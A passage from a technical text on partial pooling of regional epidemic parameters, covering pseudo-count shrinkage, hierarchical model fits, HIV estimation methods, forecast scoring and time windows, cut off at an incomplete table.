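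An earlier program by Flaxman, Vos and Murray first fitted the combined data from many areas, then used the result as the prior for a separate fit to each area. Its developers also tried a joint model but found the computation prohibitive. Jackson and colleagues fitted a joint model in one to five hours using a more efficient simulation method, and in minutes using an approximation. They divided England into 17 areas and let the overall level of the death rate vary between areas around a common mean.

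The joint fit was still difficult. For every disease, the team had to fix the parameters that control how smoothly rates change with age at values from the separate fits. Stomach and uterine cancer caused too few deaths to support area estimates without arbitrary restrictions, so the team reported only national figures for them. Adding trends over time made the joint model computationally infeasible. Without the data on new cases, the simulations did not converge within a day.

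The joint and separate models gave much the same results except at the oldest ages, where data were sparse and pooling brought the areas closer together. The separate models did better overall in cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each observation if it were fitted without that observation. However, each omitted observation was the count for one age in one area, which the neighbouring ages in that area already predict fairly well. The test therefore had limited power to detect a benefit from pooling for areas with little data of any kind. Jackson and colleagues also suspected that the published figures they used as data were themselves produced by models.

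The study did not compare the accuracy of the two-step and joint routes, so it supports the two-step route mainly on practical grounds. Epidemic forecasters have to refit their models every day or week, which is hard with a model that takes hours to fit and needs manual restrictions. An intermediate option is to fit the joint model occasionally and choose the number of pseudo-observations that best reproduces its results, as *Dynamic Models Augmented by Hierarchical Data* (2024) does for HIV.

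### Tuning M on past forecasts

A forecaster can also choose M by its effect on forecasts. For each of a series of past dates, the forecaster calculates regional rates with several values of M, using only the data before that date, and runs the model forward two weeks, then scores each M by comparing its forecasts with what happened. The forecaster should then test the best M on later dates that were not used to choose it. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses rolling forecasts of this kind to decide which sales series should share a model, with a penalty for running many models.

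The score should be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. M affects both the centre of the forecast and the width of its intervals, but the absolute error ignores width. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) discusses scores for forecasts published as intervals, including the weighted interval score, which combines the spread of the forecast with penalties for predicting too much or too little.

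Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that such scores usually grow with the size of the count, so large places dominate the average. This is a problem for tuning M, which is meant to help small places. Suppose the forecaster raises M from 200 to 667. For Region B, with 1,000 active cases, a two-week forecast using the district's transmission rate falls from 880 to 865. For the ten-case district, it falls from 7.8 to 7.1. The drop in Region B is about 20 times larger in cases, but it is only 1.7 per cent of the forecast there, compared with 10 per cent in the district.

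Bosse and colleagues suggest adding 1 to the forecasts and outcomes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and then taking logarithms before scoring. The score then measures relative error, or equivalently the error in the growth rate. When they did this for forecasts submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects predictions from many teams, the ranking of the models changed. The transformed score gave more weight to missed upswings and less to missed downturns.

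When forecasts are scored on raw counts, underestimating growth is penalised less than overestimating it by the same amount. If the error is 2 percentage points a day for 14 days, the penalty for the low forecast is 24 per cent smaller. Tuning on raw counts would thus slightly favour values of M that make recovery look too fast. A log scale can overcorrect, because with Poisson noise the smallest counts produce the largest expected scores. A square root gives Poisson counts of different sizes about equal expected scores. The forecaster can avoid choosing a scale by using the logarithmic score, the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, because such transformations do not change the differences in this score between models.

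The historical data used to choose the pooling strength must be the data that forecasters had at the time. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-examined a claim that an AI-built model beat the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions by 11 per cent. The model had used final figures, while the official forecasters had worked with early ones that authorities later revised. The two forecasts were equally accurate where the latest available figure was later revised by at most 1 per cent, but the model's score was 31 per cent better where the revision exceeded 25 per cent. The nine forecasts with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the model's total advantage. An updated version of the model did lead the rankings the following season, when its developers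 submitted forecasts in real time.

Recovery counts are especially prone to revision because they are reported in batches. Final records spread the batches over the correct days, so old raw rates look steadier than they did at the time. An M tuned on final records would probably be too small for live use. Tuning M for live use requires copies of the data saved on each date, and forecasters without them would need to start saving copies first.

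Scores for different values of M may differ very little. *Pooling ETAS triggering parameters across subduction margins* (2026) tested seven strengths of pooling for a model of earthquake aftershocks in places where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. The study scored forecasts of 909 earthquakes by information gain, a logarithmic measure of improvement. Full pooling gained 0.967 per earthquake, separate fits gained 0.933, and every intermediate strength fell between them. The study reported all seven results and did not use the test data to choose among them. A forecaster whose scores are similarly close has little reason to prefer the value of M with the highest score, and good reason not to change M whenever that value shifts.

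### Different parameters and different weeks

Each rate needs its own M because each has its own national value, spread and noise. For removal rates, an M of 200 corresponds to 20 pseudo-events and a variation between regions of 22 per cent. If death rates vary by the same percentage, they also need 20 pseudo-events, which means an M of 20,000 at a national death rate of 0.001 per day. A small region with one death in 70 case-days would then get a death rate of 0.00105, instead of the 0.0044 that an M of 200 gives. Medical care and record-keeping may vary more between regions for deaths than for recoveries, which would lower M, though not to anywhere near 200.

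Transmission rates differ more between regions than removal rates do, which favours a smaller M, but superspreading makes the counts noisier, which favours a larger one. With an invented national β of 0.12, a spread of 40 per cent and a φ of 4, M is about 208. This is close to the M of 200 for the removal rate, although the two values arise for different reasons.

Some parameters need no pooling. Jackson and colleagues pooled death rates among patients but not rates of new cases, because each area had enough direct data on new cases. The amount of pooling can also differ between regions for the same parameter. *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes with application to epidemics* (2025) splits each population's curve over time into a shared part and a part specific to that population. Its estimates of pooling strength for reproduction numbers varied substantially between European countries. In a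 separate application to COVID-19 by age, the age groups were strongly related, and sharing information between them improved predictions considerably.

The right M can change during an epidemic too. Transmission rates may be similar across a country until some regions close schools and others do not. τ² then rises, and M should fall. M also depends on the national rate. If the relative spread between districts had stayed at 22 per cent while Mumbai's recovery rate rose from 0.033 to 0.083, the right M would have fallen from 600 case-days to 240. Fixing the number of pseudo-events at 20 and dividing by the current national rate makes that adjustment automatically.

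Re-estimating the relative spread of regional rates every week is riskier. When data from five regions are compatible with any M from 27 to 500, a new estimate each week would move every small region's rate even if nothing had changed there. Averaging the estimated spread over several weeks reduces this movement. A forecaster can average over fewer weeks when outside evidence points to a change, such as a new lockdown in some regions or a new rule for closing cases.

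## Pooling inside a fitted epidemic model

The pseudo-count estimator needs a count of events and a count of case-days, but many health authorities publish only new confirmed cases, deaths, hospital admissions or the results of occasional surveys. A forecaster then has to estimate the rates by fitting the whole epidemic model. A program tries thousands of sets of rates to find the one that best matches the published figures. For each set, it runs the equations to calculate unobserved infections, works out the cases or deaths those infections would cause, and compares them with the published figures. The fitted rates are not ratios of two totals, so there is no numerator or denominator to add pseudo-counts to.

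### Parameters that trade off against each other

Suppose a region with thousands of cases reports new cases but not recoveries, and early in its epidemic cases grow by 1.4 per cent a day. Early growth equals the transmission rate β minus the removal rate γ, so β = 0.071 with γ = 0.057 fits the data, and so does β = 0.114 with γ = 0.100. If the fitting program returns the first pair and the forecaster replaces only γ with the national value of 0.100, the forecast shows cases shrinking by 2.9 per cent a day, which contradicts the region's data. Any change to γ therefore needs a matching change to β. The forecaster can either shrink the fitted estimates of β and γ together, using a matrix of weights that accounts for the trade-off between them, or pool the regions during the fit.

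Detection causes a similar problem, because many infections with poor detection can produce the same case count as few infections with good detection. Scott, Gandy and colleagues (2021) describe this in *epidemia*, a guide to the software package of that name. Bouman, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian workflow for time-varying transmission in stratified compartmental infectious disease transmission models*, needed antibody surveys, which show how many people have ever been infected, to tell the two apart in the Swiss canton of Geneva. They estimated that the authorities detected 12 per cent of COVID-19 infections in the first wave of 2020 and 55 per cent later that year. First-wave detection ranged from 3 per cent among people under 20 to 38 per cent among those aged 65 and over.

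Pooling cannot replace a survey that estimates the share of infections detected. If no region has such a survey, a detection rate common to all regions is as uncertain as separate rates would be. If one region has a survey, pooling can extend its result to the others, but only if we assume that the regions detect similar shares of infections.

### Fitting every region at once

In a joint hierarchical fit, the forecaster writes a single model for all the regions. For the transmission rate it might be

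log β in region r = μ + u_r, where u_r has mean 0 and variance τ²

Here μ is the national level, u_r is the region's deviation from it and τ² is the between-region variance. The inputs are the published series from every region. For each trial set of values, the program runs the epidemic equations for every region, scores the results against all the series and penalises large deviations, more heavily when τ is small. The program estimates τ along with the other parameters, so the forecaster does not set M. Like pseudo-counts, the penalty pulls the estimates for small regions the most. Because the program estimates all the parameters jointly, β can adjust when the model pulls γ toward the national rate.

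*A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) recommends choosing the amount of pooling case by case. It describes complete pooling as a natural first option because it has the fewest parameters, is usually easier to fit than partial pooling and predicts new data more robustly than separate fits. Separate fits can still help the forecaster decide what to pool. *Permutations accelerate Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025) first fitted an SIR model to each French department separately and found broadly consistent estimates of R0 for the first wave, from March to July 2020. The joint model therefore used one national R0 but gave each department its own starting numbers of infected and removed people and a parameter for local conditions. Such agreement is weaker evidence for departments with few cases, where the prior determines much of the estimate.

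Regions can also share information without being shrunk toward a single national average. *A computationally efficient framework for realistic epidemic modelling* (2025) fitted COVID-19 data for UK regions and age groups jointly. It linked the transmission parameters across regions and over time through a Gaussian Markov random field, a distribution in which each value depends directly on only a few others. This keeps the calculations manageable when there are many regions and weeks.

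Scott and colleagues built their package for joint fits. It calculates infections from the reproduction number R in the same way as EpiEstim, but treats them as unobserved, so it needs a second equation:

expected deaths today = fatality rate × earlier infections, weighted by the time from infection to death

One analysis estimated how five measures, including school closures and lockdowns, affected transmission in 11 European countries in early 2020. Each country has its own starting R. Each measure has an average effect plus a deviation for each country, and the model estimates how widely the deviations spread. With only 11 countries, the prior on the spread between countries matters. Its average spread for starting levels of transmission is four times its average spread for the effect of a measure.

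The drawback is computing time, because the program has to recalculate the epidemic in every country for every trial set of values. Scott and colleagues used a faster approximation for the 11 countries and reported that the full calculation gave much the same results. A more detailed model can sometimes be faster. Their basic model of the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore took 93 seconds to fit, while a version that allowed random variation in each day's infections took 18 seconds, despite having 87 more parameters. They suspect the extra variation makes the calculation easier. It also widened the intervals around R when infections were few. The basic model treats infections as an exact consequence of R, so it is too confident when counts are low, which is a particular problem for small regions.

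Bouman and colleagues gave each of their three age groups its own detection rates and transmission curve, without pooling them. On simulated data, the model recovered the true transmission curves well where there were enough cases, but less well where there were few. Partial pooling could help there, though they did not try it. The choice of numerical method for solving the equations changed the speed of the fit by a factor of 1,000 in some cases. A constant overdispersion factor φ best described the noise in Geneva's case counts, as a Poisson distribution allowed too little variation and a negative binomial too much.

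### Reweighting separate fits

Estimating HIV epidemics raises the same difficulties over decades instead of weeks. In 2022, 170 countries used Spectrum, software from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS. Its Estimation and Projection Package (EPP) divides adults aged 15 to 49 into susceptible and infected people and lets the infection rate change from year to year. It has eight parameters to estimate, including the year the epidemic began. The main data are HIV tests of pregnant women at antenatal clinics. These measure prevalence, the share of people living with HIV, which depends on all earlier infections and deaths. Fitting the model to even one area is slow, because quite different combinations of parameters can match the data about equally well.

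Bao, Mahy and colleagues (2014), in *A Hierarchical Model for Estimating HIV Epidemics*, found a way to pool areas without running the epidemic model again. A joint hierarchical model and a set of separate fits calculate the probability of the data in the same way, and differ only in the prior. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster can therefore convert the separate results into joint ones by changing their weights:

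1. Fit each area separately, and keep a large set of possible parameter values with a weight for each.
2. Pick one set of values at random from each area to make a combination for the whole country, and repeat this up to a million times.
3. Multiply the areas' weights together, then multiply by the ratio of the hierarchical prior to the separate priors. Combinations in which the areas resemble one another gain weight.
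4. Draw the final results from the combinations in proportion to their weights.

The hierarchical prior must specify how similar the areas are. The 2014 paper estimated this similarity from 15 African countries with good data for both urban and rural areas. The year the epidemic began had a standard deviation of 2.9 years between areas of the same country and 4.9 years between countries, so one area's starting year is a useful guide to another's in the same country. For the parameter linking the infection rate to prevalence, the standard deviation was 0.25 within countries and 0.17 between them, so borrowing it from another area would help little.

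Bao, Niu and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating HIV Epidemics for Sub-National Areas*, replaced the hierarchical prior with a mixture of that prior and the separate priors. The mixture allows for countries whose areas have unrelated epidemics. It also puts a lower bound on the ratio in step 3, so no combination loses all its weight. The reweighting took less than 10 seconds per country.

The method's weakness is that a few combinations can get most of the weight. On average, 1,000 final draws contained 801 different sets of values in the separate fits but only 537 after reweighting. For urban Benin the number fell from 808 to 152. The problem grows with the number of areas, because a random combination has to be plausible in all of them at once. The 2014 paper applied the method to Nigeria's 37 areas and improved the fit in 34, but *Dynamic Models Augmented by Hierarchical Data*, a later study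 by Le Bao, Xiaoyue Niu, Tim Brown and Jeffrey Imai-Eaton, reports that it fails when there are too many areas.

The 2015 paper also tested forecasts by withholding the last three years of data from 41 areas in 20 countries and predicting the prevalence at antenatal clinics. The mean absolute error fell from 2.23 percentage points with separate fits to 2.18 with reweighting. The error fell by more than 0.05 points in 13 areas and rose by more than that in one, rural Burundi. Nothing in the earlier urban or rural data could have predicted the decline in prevalence there.

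In a harder test, one area at a time had only six years of data, taken from the middle of its record. Forecasts again improved by 0.05 points on average, but the error in reconstructing the early years fell from 5.01 to 4.46. That error fell from 9.44 to 3.60 in urban Botswana but rose from 4.60 to 6.16 in rural Botswana. Pooling therefore helped much more with reconstructing missing early years than with forecasting, at least for a disease whose prevalence changes slowly.

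### Adding pseudo-data to each region

*Dynamic Models Augmented by Hierarchical Data* takes the pooling out of the epidemic model altogether:

1. Fit a regression to the clinic data from all areas. It contains no infections or deaths, only a smooth national curve of prevalence over time and deviations from it for each area and clinic.
2. Turn the regression's prediction for each area and year into an artificial survey, in which K people take a test and the predicted share of them are positive.
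3. Add the artificial surveys to the area's real data, as if another clinic had reported them, and fit EPP to that area alone.

Suppose clinics in a hypothetical area tested 300 women in one year and 12 were positive, or 4 per cent, while the regression predicts 6 per cent. Setting K to 300 adds 300 artificial tests, 18 of them positive. The combined rate for that year is then 5 per cent, although the model's curve also has to fit every other year.

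K is a number of people, as in the beta prior for a share, but the artificial surveys pull each area toward its own predicted curve instead of a single national average. That prediction relies partly on the area's real tests, so those tests count twice, and too large a K makes the estimate look too certain.

The team therefore tried eight values of K between 25 and 3,200 for each area. For each value, they fitted a smooth curve to the area's real and artificial data, without the epidemic model. They then compared the result with the area's estimate from the hierarchical regression over all areas, and chose the K that gave the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence depends on spread as well as centre, so a K that makes the estimate too certain increases it. The team did not fit a hierarchical epidemic model, so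 it is unknown whether one would pool the areas to the same extent.

EPP also makes a small correction unrelated to K, adding 0.5 to each clinic's positives and 1 to its tests before converting the share testing positive to a normal scale. Otherwise, the conversion would give minus infinity for a clinic with no positives. A clinic with no positives among 100 tests counts as 0.5/101, or about 0.5 per cent.

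The Nigerian test covered 36 states and the federal capital, each with six to nine years of data from two to eight clinics. The team randomly set aside half of each clinic's observations, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the ones set aside, repeating this with ten different splits. Thailand has some of the best data on high-risk groups, so the team deliberately made the data sparse. For each of four regions, they kept three years of data from each of three sites and predicted the other observations of HIV prevalence among indirect sex workers, who work from places such as bars rather than brothels.

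| | Nigeria, separate fits | Nigeria, with pseudo-data | Thailand, separate fits | Thailand, with pseudo-data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (percentage points) | 2.39 | 2.13 | 4.44 | 2.53 |
| Width of 95% interval (percentage points) | 7.89 | 6.45 | 11.76 | 7.43 |
| Coverage of 95% interval | 84.6% | 82.0% | 81.2% | 80.7% |

In Nigeria the error fell by more than 10 per cent in 16 areas, fell by less in 20, and rose by 6.4 per cent in one. The chosen K was mostly between 200 and 800, similar to the real sample sizes. The larger gain in Thailand is consistent with the sparser data there. With all the Thai data included, adding the artificial surveys changed the estimates little, as it should when regions are well measured.

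Pooling narrowed intervals that were already too narrow, so their coverage moved further from 95 per cent. Counting an area's tests twice may have contributed.

Both tests held out random observations from the period the data covered, often while keeping observations from earlier and later years in the fit. They therefore measure how well the method fills gaps in past data, not how well it forecasts. The 2015 paper tested three-year forecasts. It pooled differently, but its gain of only 0.05 points suggests that the improvement in Nigeria and Thailand may not carry over to forecasts.

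An earlier version of the method shows the risk of a large K. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Structure Into Dynamic Systems* (Bao, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), K was the total number of artificial tests for an area over all years, not the number per year, and the team looked for one value to use everywhere. In Nigeria, a K of 200 reduced the error in 337 of 370 test sets, with a median reduction of 3.1 per cent. Larger values raised the median reduction to as much as 5.0 per cent but increased the error by 20 per cent or more in a few test sets. The team recommended 200, giving up some of the average gain to protect areas that differ from the rest.

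The 2019 paper also compared regressions without the epidemic model. In Nigeria, a single national curve reduced error by 36 per cent compared with separate curves for each area, and partial pooling reduced it by 37 per cent. Tighter priors on the separate curves removed much of that difference, but partial pooling still had about 10 per cent lower error. When data are this sparse, having some constraint on the separate curves matters more than the exact form it takes.

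The method takes longer than fitting each area alone without pseudo-data. For Nigeria, the 2024 paper reports 16.3 minutes for one area without pseudo-data, compared with 24.0 minutes for the epidemic model and 22.5 minutes for the regressions and the choice of K when pseudo-data are used. The abstract's claim that the method does not increase the computational burden is true only in comparison with a joint fit. The epidemic model still runs separately for each area, so a country can fit its areas in parallel and keep its existing software. UNAIDS has added the method to EPP. For a daily or weekly epidemic forecast, a regression on cases or admissions could supply the pseudo-data in the same way, though the HIV studies do not test this.

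### How the pooling structure can affect conclusions

In all these methods, the modeller decides which parameters may differ between regions, and only those parameters can reflect regional differences. Suppose the invented region that publishes no recoveries has a true removal rate of 0.057, but the model gives every region a rate of 0.100. The fit will then put the region's transmission rate at 0.114 instead of 0.071. A two-week forecast will hardly change, because the growth rate is the same. However, the fitted rates will imply that a 12 per cent cut in transmission would stop the growth, when the region needs a 20 per cent cut.

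Researchers disputed a choice of this kind when estimating the effects of European lockdowns. In a 2020 study in *Nature*, Flaxman and colleagues used deaths up to early May to estimate the effects of the five measures that later appeared in the *epidemia* example. Their model gave each measure the same proportional effect on R in all 11 countries, but added a country-specific effect for the last measure each country introduced. They concluded that lockdown had reduced transmission by 81 per cent, and that the data could not separate the effects of the other measures.

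Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the published code. Sweden had no lockdown, and its last measure was a ban on public events. The model estimated that the ban reduced transmission by 71 per cent in Sweden and by less than 2 per cent in the other ten countries. An earlier version had applied the country-specific effect to lockdown. When Soltesz and colleagues restored that arrangement, the model explained the fall in Swedish deaths less well, and its estimates of the measures' effects changed.

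Soltesz and colleagues also changed the definitions of the Swedish measures. Versions of the original model had dated the ban on gatherings either to 12 March, when Sweden prohibited those of more than 500 people, or to 29 March, when the limit fell to 50. It was also debatable whether moving only older students online counted as closing schools. These choices changed which measure came last, and each time the model attributed most of the fall in transmission to whichever did. Soltesz and colleagues blamed the short intervals between measures, which meant that several explanations could fit the deaths. They argued that the model was too flexible and that its assumptions had been mistaken for findings.

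Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues replied in the same issue. They accepted that Sweden needed a large country-specific effect and that their paper could have said so more explicitly, but argued that full pooling was less robust. When they left out one country at a time, the fully pooled estimates depended heavily on whether Sweden was included. Their original model and a new version that partially pooled every measure both gave consistent results whichever country they omitted. They recommended the new version for future work because it favours no particular country or measure.

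They also compared the probability that lockdown was the most effective measure under each version of the model. It was 76 per cent with full pooling, 96 per cent when they averaged separate fits for each country, and 100 per cent in both the original model and the partially pooled one. Lockdown came first in every version, which supports their main conclusion. However, confidence in that ranking ranged from moderate to certain on the same death data, depending on the pooling structure, which supports the criticism. Leaving out countries doesn't answer the objection about dates either, because countries throughout Europe introduced their measures close together.

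Flaxman and colleagues also simulated epidemics in the 11 countries using the real dates of the measures. They gave one measure an average effect of 59 per cent and the others 5 per cent, and added an unrecorded influence that varied by country. Their original model recovered the strong effect, whether it belonged to lockdown, school closure or self-isolation. Since they generated the epidemics from the model, the test shows that it can find a strong effect when its assumptions are roughly right. They acknowledged that the converse does not necessarily follow. A regional forecaster can check for the same weakness by refitting the model with a different parameter free to vary between regions and seeing whether the forecasts and the explanation for them change.

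## Local responsiveness against national stability

Pooling pulls every region's estimate toward the national average, even when the region's true rate is far from it. The local weight w determines how much noise pooling removes and how much error it adds, so a forecaster can work out when pooling makes the estimates more accurate.

### Noise removed, bias added

Let θ be a region's true rate and θ0 the national one. The raw rate has a sampling variance of θ/E, and giving it the weight w multiplies that variance by w². On average, the shrunk rate also keeps only the fraction w of the gap between θ and θ0, so it misses the true rate by (1 − w) × (θ − θ0). Adding the variance to the square of this bias gives the expected squared error:

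expected squared error = w² × θ/E + (1 − w)² × (θ − θ0)²

For the raw rate, w is 1 and the error is θ/E. Shrinking is therefore better when

(1 − w)² × (θ − θ0)² < (1 − w²) × θ/E

Dividing both sides by (1 − w)² leaves the factor (1 + w)/(1 − w) on the right, which equals (2E + M)/M. The break-even condition is

(θ − θ0)² < ((2E + M)/M) × θ/E

Region A has 70 case-days. With M at 200 and θ0 at 0.10, the factor is 1.7 and the condition holds for true removal rates between about 0.06 and 0.16. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for an invented region of this size.

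| True rate | Typical error, raw rate | Typical error, shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| 0.06 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 0.08 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| 0.16 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 0.20 | 0.053 | 0.075 |

Shrinking cuts the error by half or more when a region's true rate is near the national rate, but can nearly double it when the two are far apart. The range of regional rates where shrinking helps extends further above 0.10 than below it because the raw estimate is noisier at higher rates.

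The forecaster doesn't know θ, so can't use the condition to tell whether pooling will help a particular region. The forecaster can use it to estimate how many regions pooling will harm. If true rates vary as much as an M of 200 implies, with a standard deviation of 0.022, about 3 per cent of regions this small lie outside the range. If the standard deviation is actually 0.05, about a third do, which is why too large an M is so harmful.

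For a region with 7,000 case-days, the range of true rates for which shrinking helps narrows to between 0.073 and 0.137, but shrinking also changes the error much less. At a true rate of 0.05, it raises the typical error only from 0.0027 to 0.0029. Overdispersion widens the range because it makes the raw rate noisier. With φ at 4 and M still at 200, shrinking helps Region A for any true rate between 0.04 and 0.26.

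### A two-week forecast of a local outbreak

A small error in an estimated transmission rate becomes a large error in projected cases after two weeks. In a hypothetical country, γ is 0.10 everywhere and the national β is 0.15. One region with 70 case-days in the past week has an outbreak with a true β of 0.25. Almost everyone is still susceptible, so active cases grow at a rate of β − γ per day and multiply by e^(14 × (β − γ)) over 14 days.

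| Transmission rate used | β | 14-day growth | Ten cases become |
|---|---|---|---|
| True local rate | 0.25 | 8.2-fold | 82 |
| National rate | 0.15 | 2.0-fold | 20 |
| Shrunk rate, on average | 0.176 | 2.9-fold | 29 |

(Daily steps, as in the first section, would give 7.1-fold growth instead of 8.2.) The shrunk rate corrects little of the national forecast's error. For a region of this size, the break-even range for β runs from 0.10 to 0.22, so this region would do better with its raw rate. But the raw rate also forecasts poorly. An error of one standard error in the raw rate multiplies or divides the forecast by 2.3, so a forecaster using it could easily predict anything from 3.5-fold to 19-fold growth.

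For a region of the same size with a true β of 0.15, the raw estimate has a standard error of 0.046. An error of that size multiplies or divides the 14-day forecast by about 1.9. Shrinking reduces that factor to about 1.2. Without shrinking, an ordinary region's forecast would swing from week to week between roughly no growth and nearly fourfold growth, even if transmission did not change.

Local data gain weight as they accumulate. A region with a steady ten active cases needs 20 days to collect 200 case-days and reach a local weight of one half, provided the forecaster keeps all 20 days of data. With a seven-day window, the region never has more than 70 case-days, so its weight stays at 0.26. In a real outbreak, case-days accumulate faster because the number of active cases grows. In the example, the region's latest week contains 200 case-days about ten days after the outbreak starts, when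 it has about 46 active cases.

### Borrowing from the region's own past

A longer window uses data from the region's own earlier weeks instead of from other regions. Suppose a hypothetical region's β jumps from 0.15 to 0.25, with M still at 200. The table holds active cases at ten to isolate the effect of the window, though in reality they would grow.

| Window | Local weight | Standard error of shrunk rate at β = 0.15 | Average estimate 7 days after the jump | Average estimate once the window has passed the jump |
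|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.26 | 0.012 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| 14 days | 0.41 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| 28 days | 0.58 | 0.014 | 0.165 | 0.208 |

Without pooling, a longer window would reduce noise. With a fixed M, it reduces noise in the shrunk rate only once E exceeds M, because the extra data also raise the local weight. A longer window lets a lasting local difference come through more fully but slows the response to a new one.

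The same trade-off occurs in estimates of the reproduction number R. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* warns that longer windows blur changes that may be biologically meaningful, and that estimates lag when they are assigned to the window's last day instead of its middle. In the simulations in *EpiLPS*, EpiEstim's weekly estimates trailed the true curve for this reason, while daily windows reduced the lag but were noisier. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* uses a five-day window as a compromise.

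A forecaster can also choose the window length by checking how well each option predicted past cases. *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation* tries every window from two days to half the length of the epidemic and keeps the one with the smallest accumulated error in predicting the next day's cases. *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence* compares that approach with weekly and monthly windows, and with a filter that updates its estimate each day and needs no window.

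Discounting is a simple filter of this kind. Each day, the forecaster multiplies the accumulated events and case-days by a factor such as 0.9, then adds the new day's counts. With a steady ten active cases, the discounted total settles at 100 case-days. Seven days after conditions change, about 52 per cent of the total comes from days since the change. Old data fade gradually, so the estimate doesn't jump as it can when an unusual day drops out of a moving window.

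The forecaster can borrow from the past and from the nation at once by adding two sets of pseudo-counts:

shrunk rate = (Y + H × θp + M × θ0) / (E + H + M)

Here θp is the region's own raw rate over earlier weeks, and H is the number of past case-days to count. Suppose the ten-case district had 17 recoveries in 280 case-days over the previous four weeks, and the forecaster counts them at half weight. H is then 140, and the past recoveries count as 8.5. The estimate becomes (4 + 8.5 + 20) / (70 + 140 + 200), or 0.079, compared with 0.089 without the past data. The past counts should be raw, because last week's shrunk rate already contains the national pseudo-counts and using it would count them twice.

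Past weeks help estimate the district's recovery rate because slow recovery or slow paperwork tends to last. They are less useful for estimating transmission, which can change suddenly. If the outbreak region recorded 18 new infections in its 70 case-days, adding only the national pseudo-counts would give an estimated β of 0.178. Also adding 140 past case-days at a rate of 0.15 would lower the estimate to 0.168, further from the true 0.25. She et al. likewise found that a county's own past data were a poor substitute for data from other counties.

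### Rates that move in steps

Estimating a rate over a window assumes that it changes gradually, but a lockdown can change it in a day. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2020), in *Time Fused Coefficient SIR Model with Application to COVID-19 Epidemic*, gave β and γ a separate value each day and shrank the daily changes toward zero. Most of these changes end up close to zero, so the estimated rates are nearly constant for stretches, with occasional jumps.

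The comparison covered three priors for the daily changes, all of which allow a few large changes. The Student-t distribution resembles a normal distribution but makes extreme values more likely. The horseshoe combines strong overall shrinkage with a separate scale for each day, so it can shrink large individual changes less. The spike-and-slab prior assumes that each change comes either from a narrow distribution around zero or from a wide one.

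In the simulations, both rates changed on days 20, 40 and 60 of an 80-day epidemic. All three priors recovered the rates well, but the errors were largest around those days. Shrinkage over time therefore has the same weakness as shrinkage between regions, because the estimates are worst when conditions depart from what the prior favours. The Student-t prior gave steadier estimates than the other two in populations of one million, but the difference was smaller in populations of ten million.

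Yang and colleagues simulated populations far larger than a small district, and the three counties in their real data were Los Angeles, Miami-Dade and New York City. With ten active cases and only one or two new infections a day, it would be hard to tell a jump from chance. They also analysed each place separately, and suggested that future work look for groups of states with similar patterns.

*A real-time regional model for COVID-19* (Engebretsen, Diz-Lois Palomares and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of Norway in which people move between the 11 counties according to mobile phone data, and transmission stays constant between set dates called changepoints. The national version had 14 changepoints, and so 15 transmission levels, by April 2021. Giving every county the same number would have required 165 levels. The team used 94, or between eight and nine per county, because the shortage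 of data made county levels much harder to estimate than national ones.

The counties' estimates differed greatly in precision. For the months after the first lockdown eased, the reproduction number in Oslo was 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.13. In Nordland, which has about a third of Oslo's population and had few cases, it was 0.63, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.08. The team estimated three other quantities, the detection rate, the testing delay and the number of undetected imported cases, for the whole country first, then used the results as priors for the regional fit.

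The researchers chose the changepoints by hand, guided by changes in local policy and infection levels, and reported that the model performs badly without a changepoint where transmission changes significantly. Forecasts made on 1 April 2021 were too high for the county of Viken because new restrictions from late March had not yet affected the data. Letting transmission vary by county still gave better county forecasts than using a single national transmission level on the five dates tested. The two versions also calculated hospital admission risks differently, so the county transmission rates may not account for the whole improvement.

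Engebretsen and colleagues suggested detecting changepoints from the data, and *Bayesian changepoint detection for epidemic models* does this for an SIR model of the UK epidemic, including the arrival of the Omicron variant. A small region would rarely have enough data to date a change. A forecaster could instead take the dates from national data and known local measures, then partially pool the size of each change across regions, though the Norwegian study did not try this.

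### Letting outliers escape

With a gamma prior, the estimator keeps the same fraction of the gap between the raw and national rates, however large the gap. Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2019), in *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data*, object that this can hide hotspots, illustrating the problem with crime counts. They instead give each region its own scale, which multiplies the mean of its gamma prior. If the distribution of these scales has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are not too unlikely, a very large count can outweigh the national prior.

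An estimator is tail-robust if the difference between its estimate and the observed count vanishes as the count grows. With an ordinary gamma prior, the difference grows in proportion to the count. For a broad class of heavy-tailed priors, it provably approaches a constant that depends only on how fast the tail of the scales' distribution falls. If the scales have an inverse-gamma distribution, the estimate ends up a fixed amount below the count as the count grows, and this shortfall is small if the tail is heavy enough. With a new distribution, called extremely heavy-tailed, the shortfall vanishes.

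In simulations, the inverse-gamma prior was more accurate for small counts, while the extremely heavy-tailed prior gave better intervals for large counts. On crime data from the Tokyo area, both found hotspots that the gamma prior missed.

A mixture prior is easier to calculate. Suppose that 95 per cent of regions have transmission rates drawn from the usual gamma prior, with a mean of 0.15 and an M of 200, and the other 5 per cent have rates drawn from a much wider gamma prior, with the same mean and an M of 10. The forecaster calculates an estimate under each prior and averages the two, weighting each estimate by its prior's share of regions times the probability of the observed count under that prior.

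| New infections in 70 case-days | Raw β | One gamma prior | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
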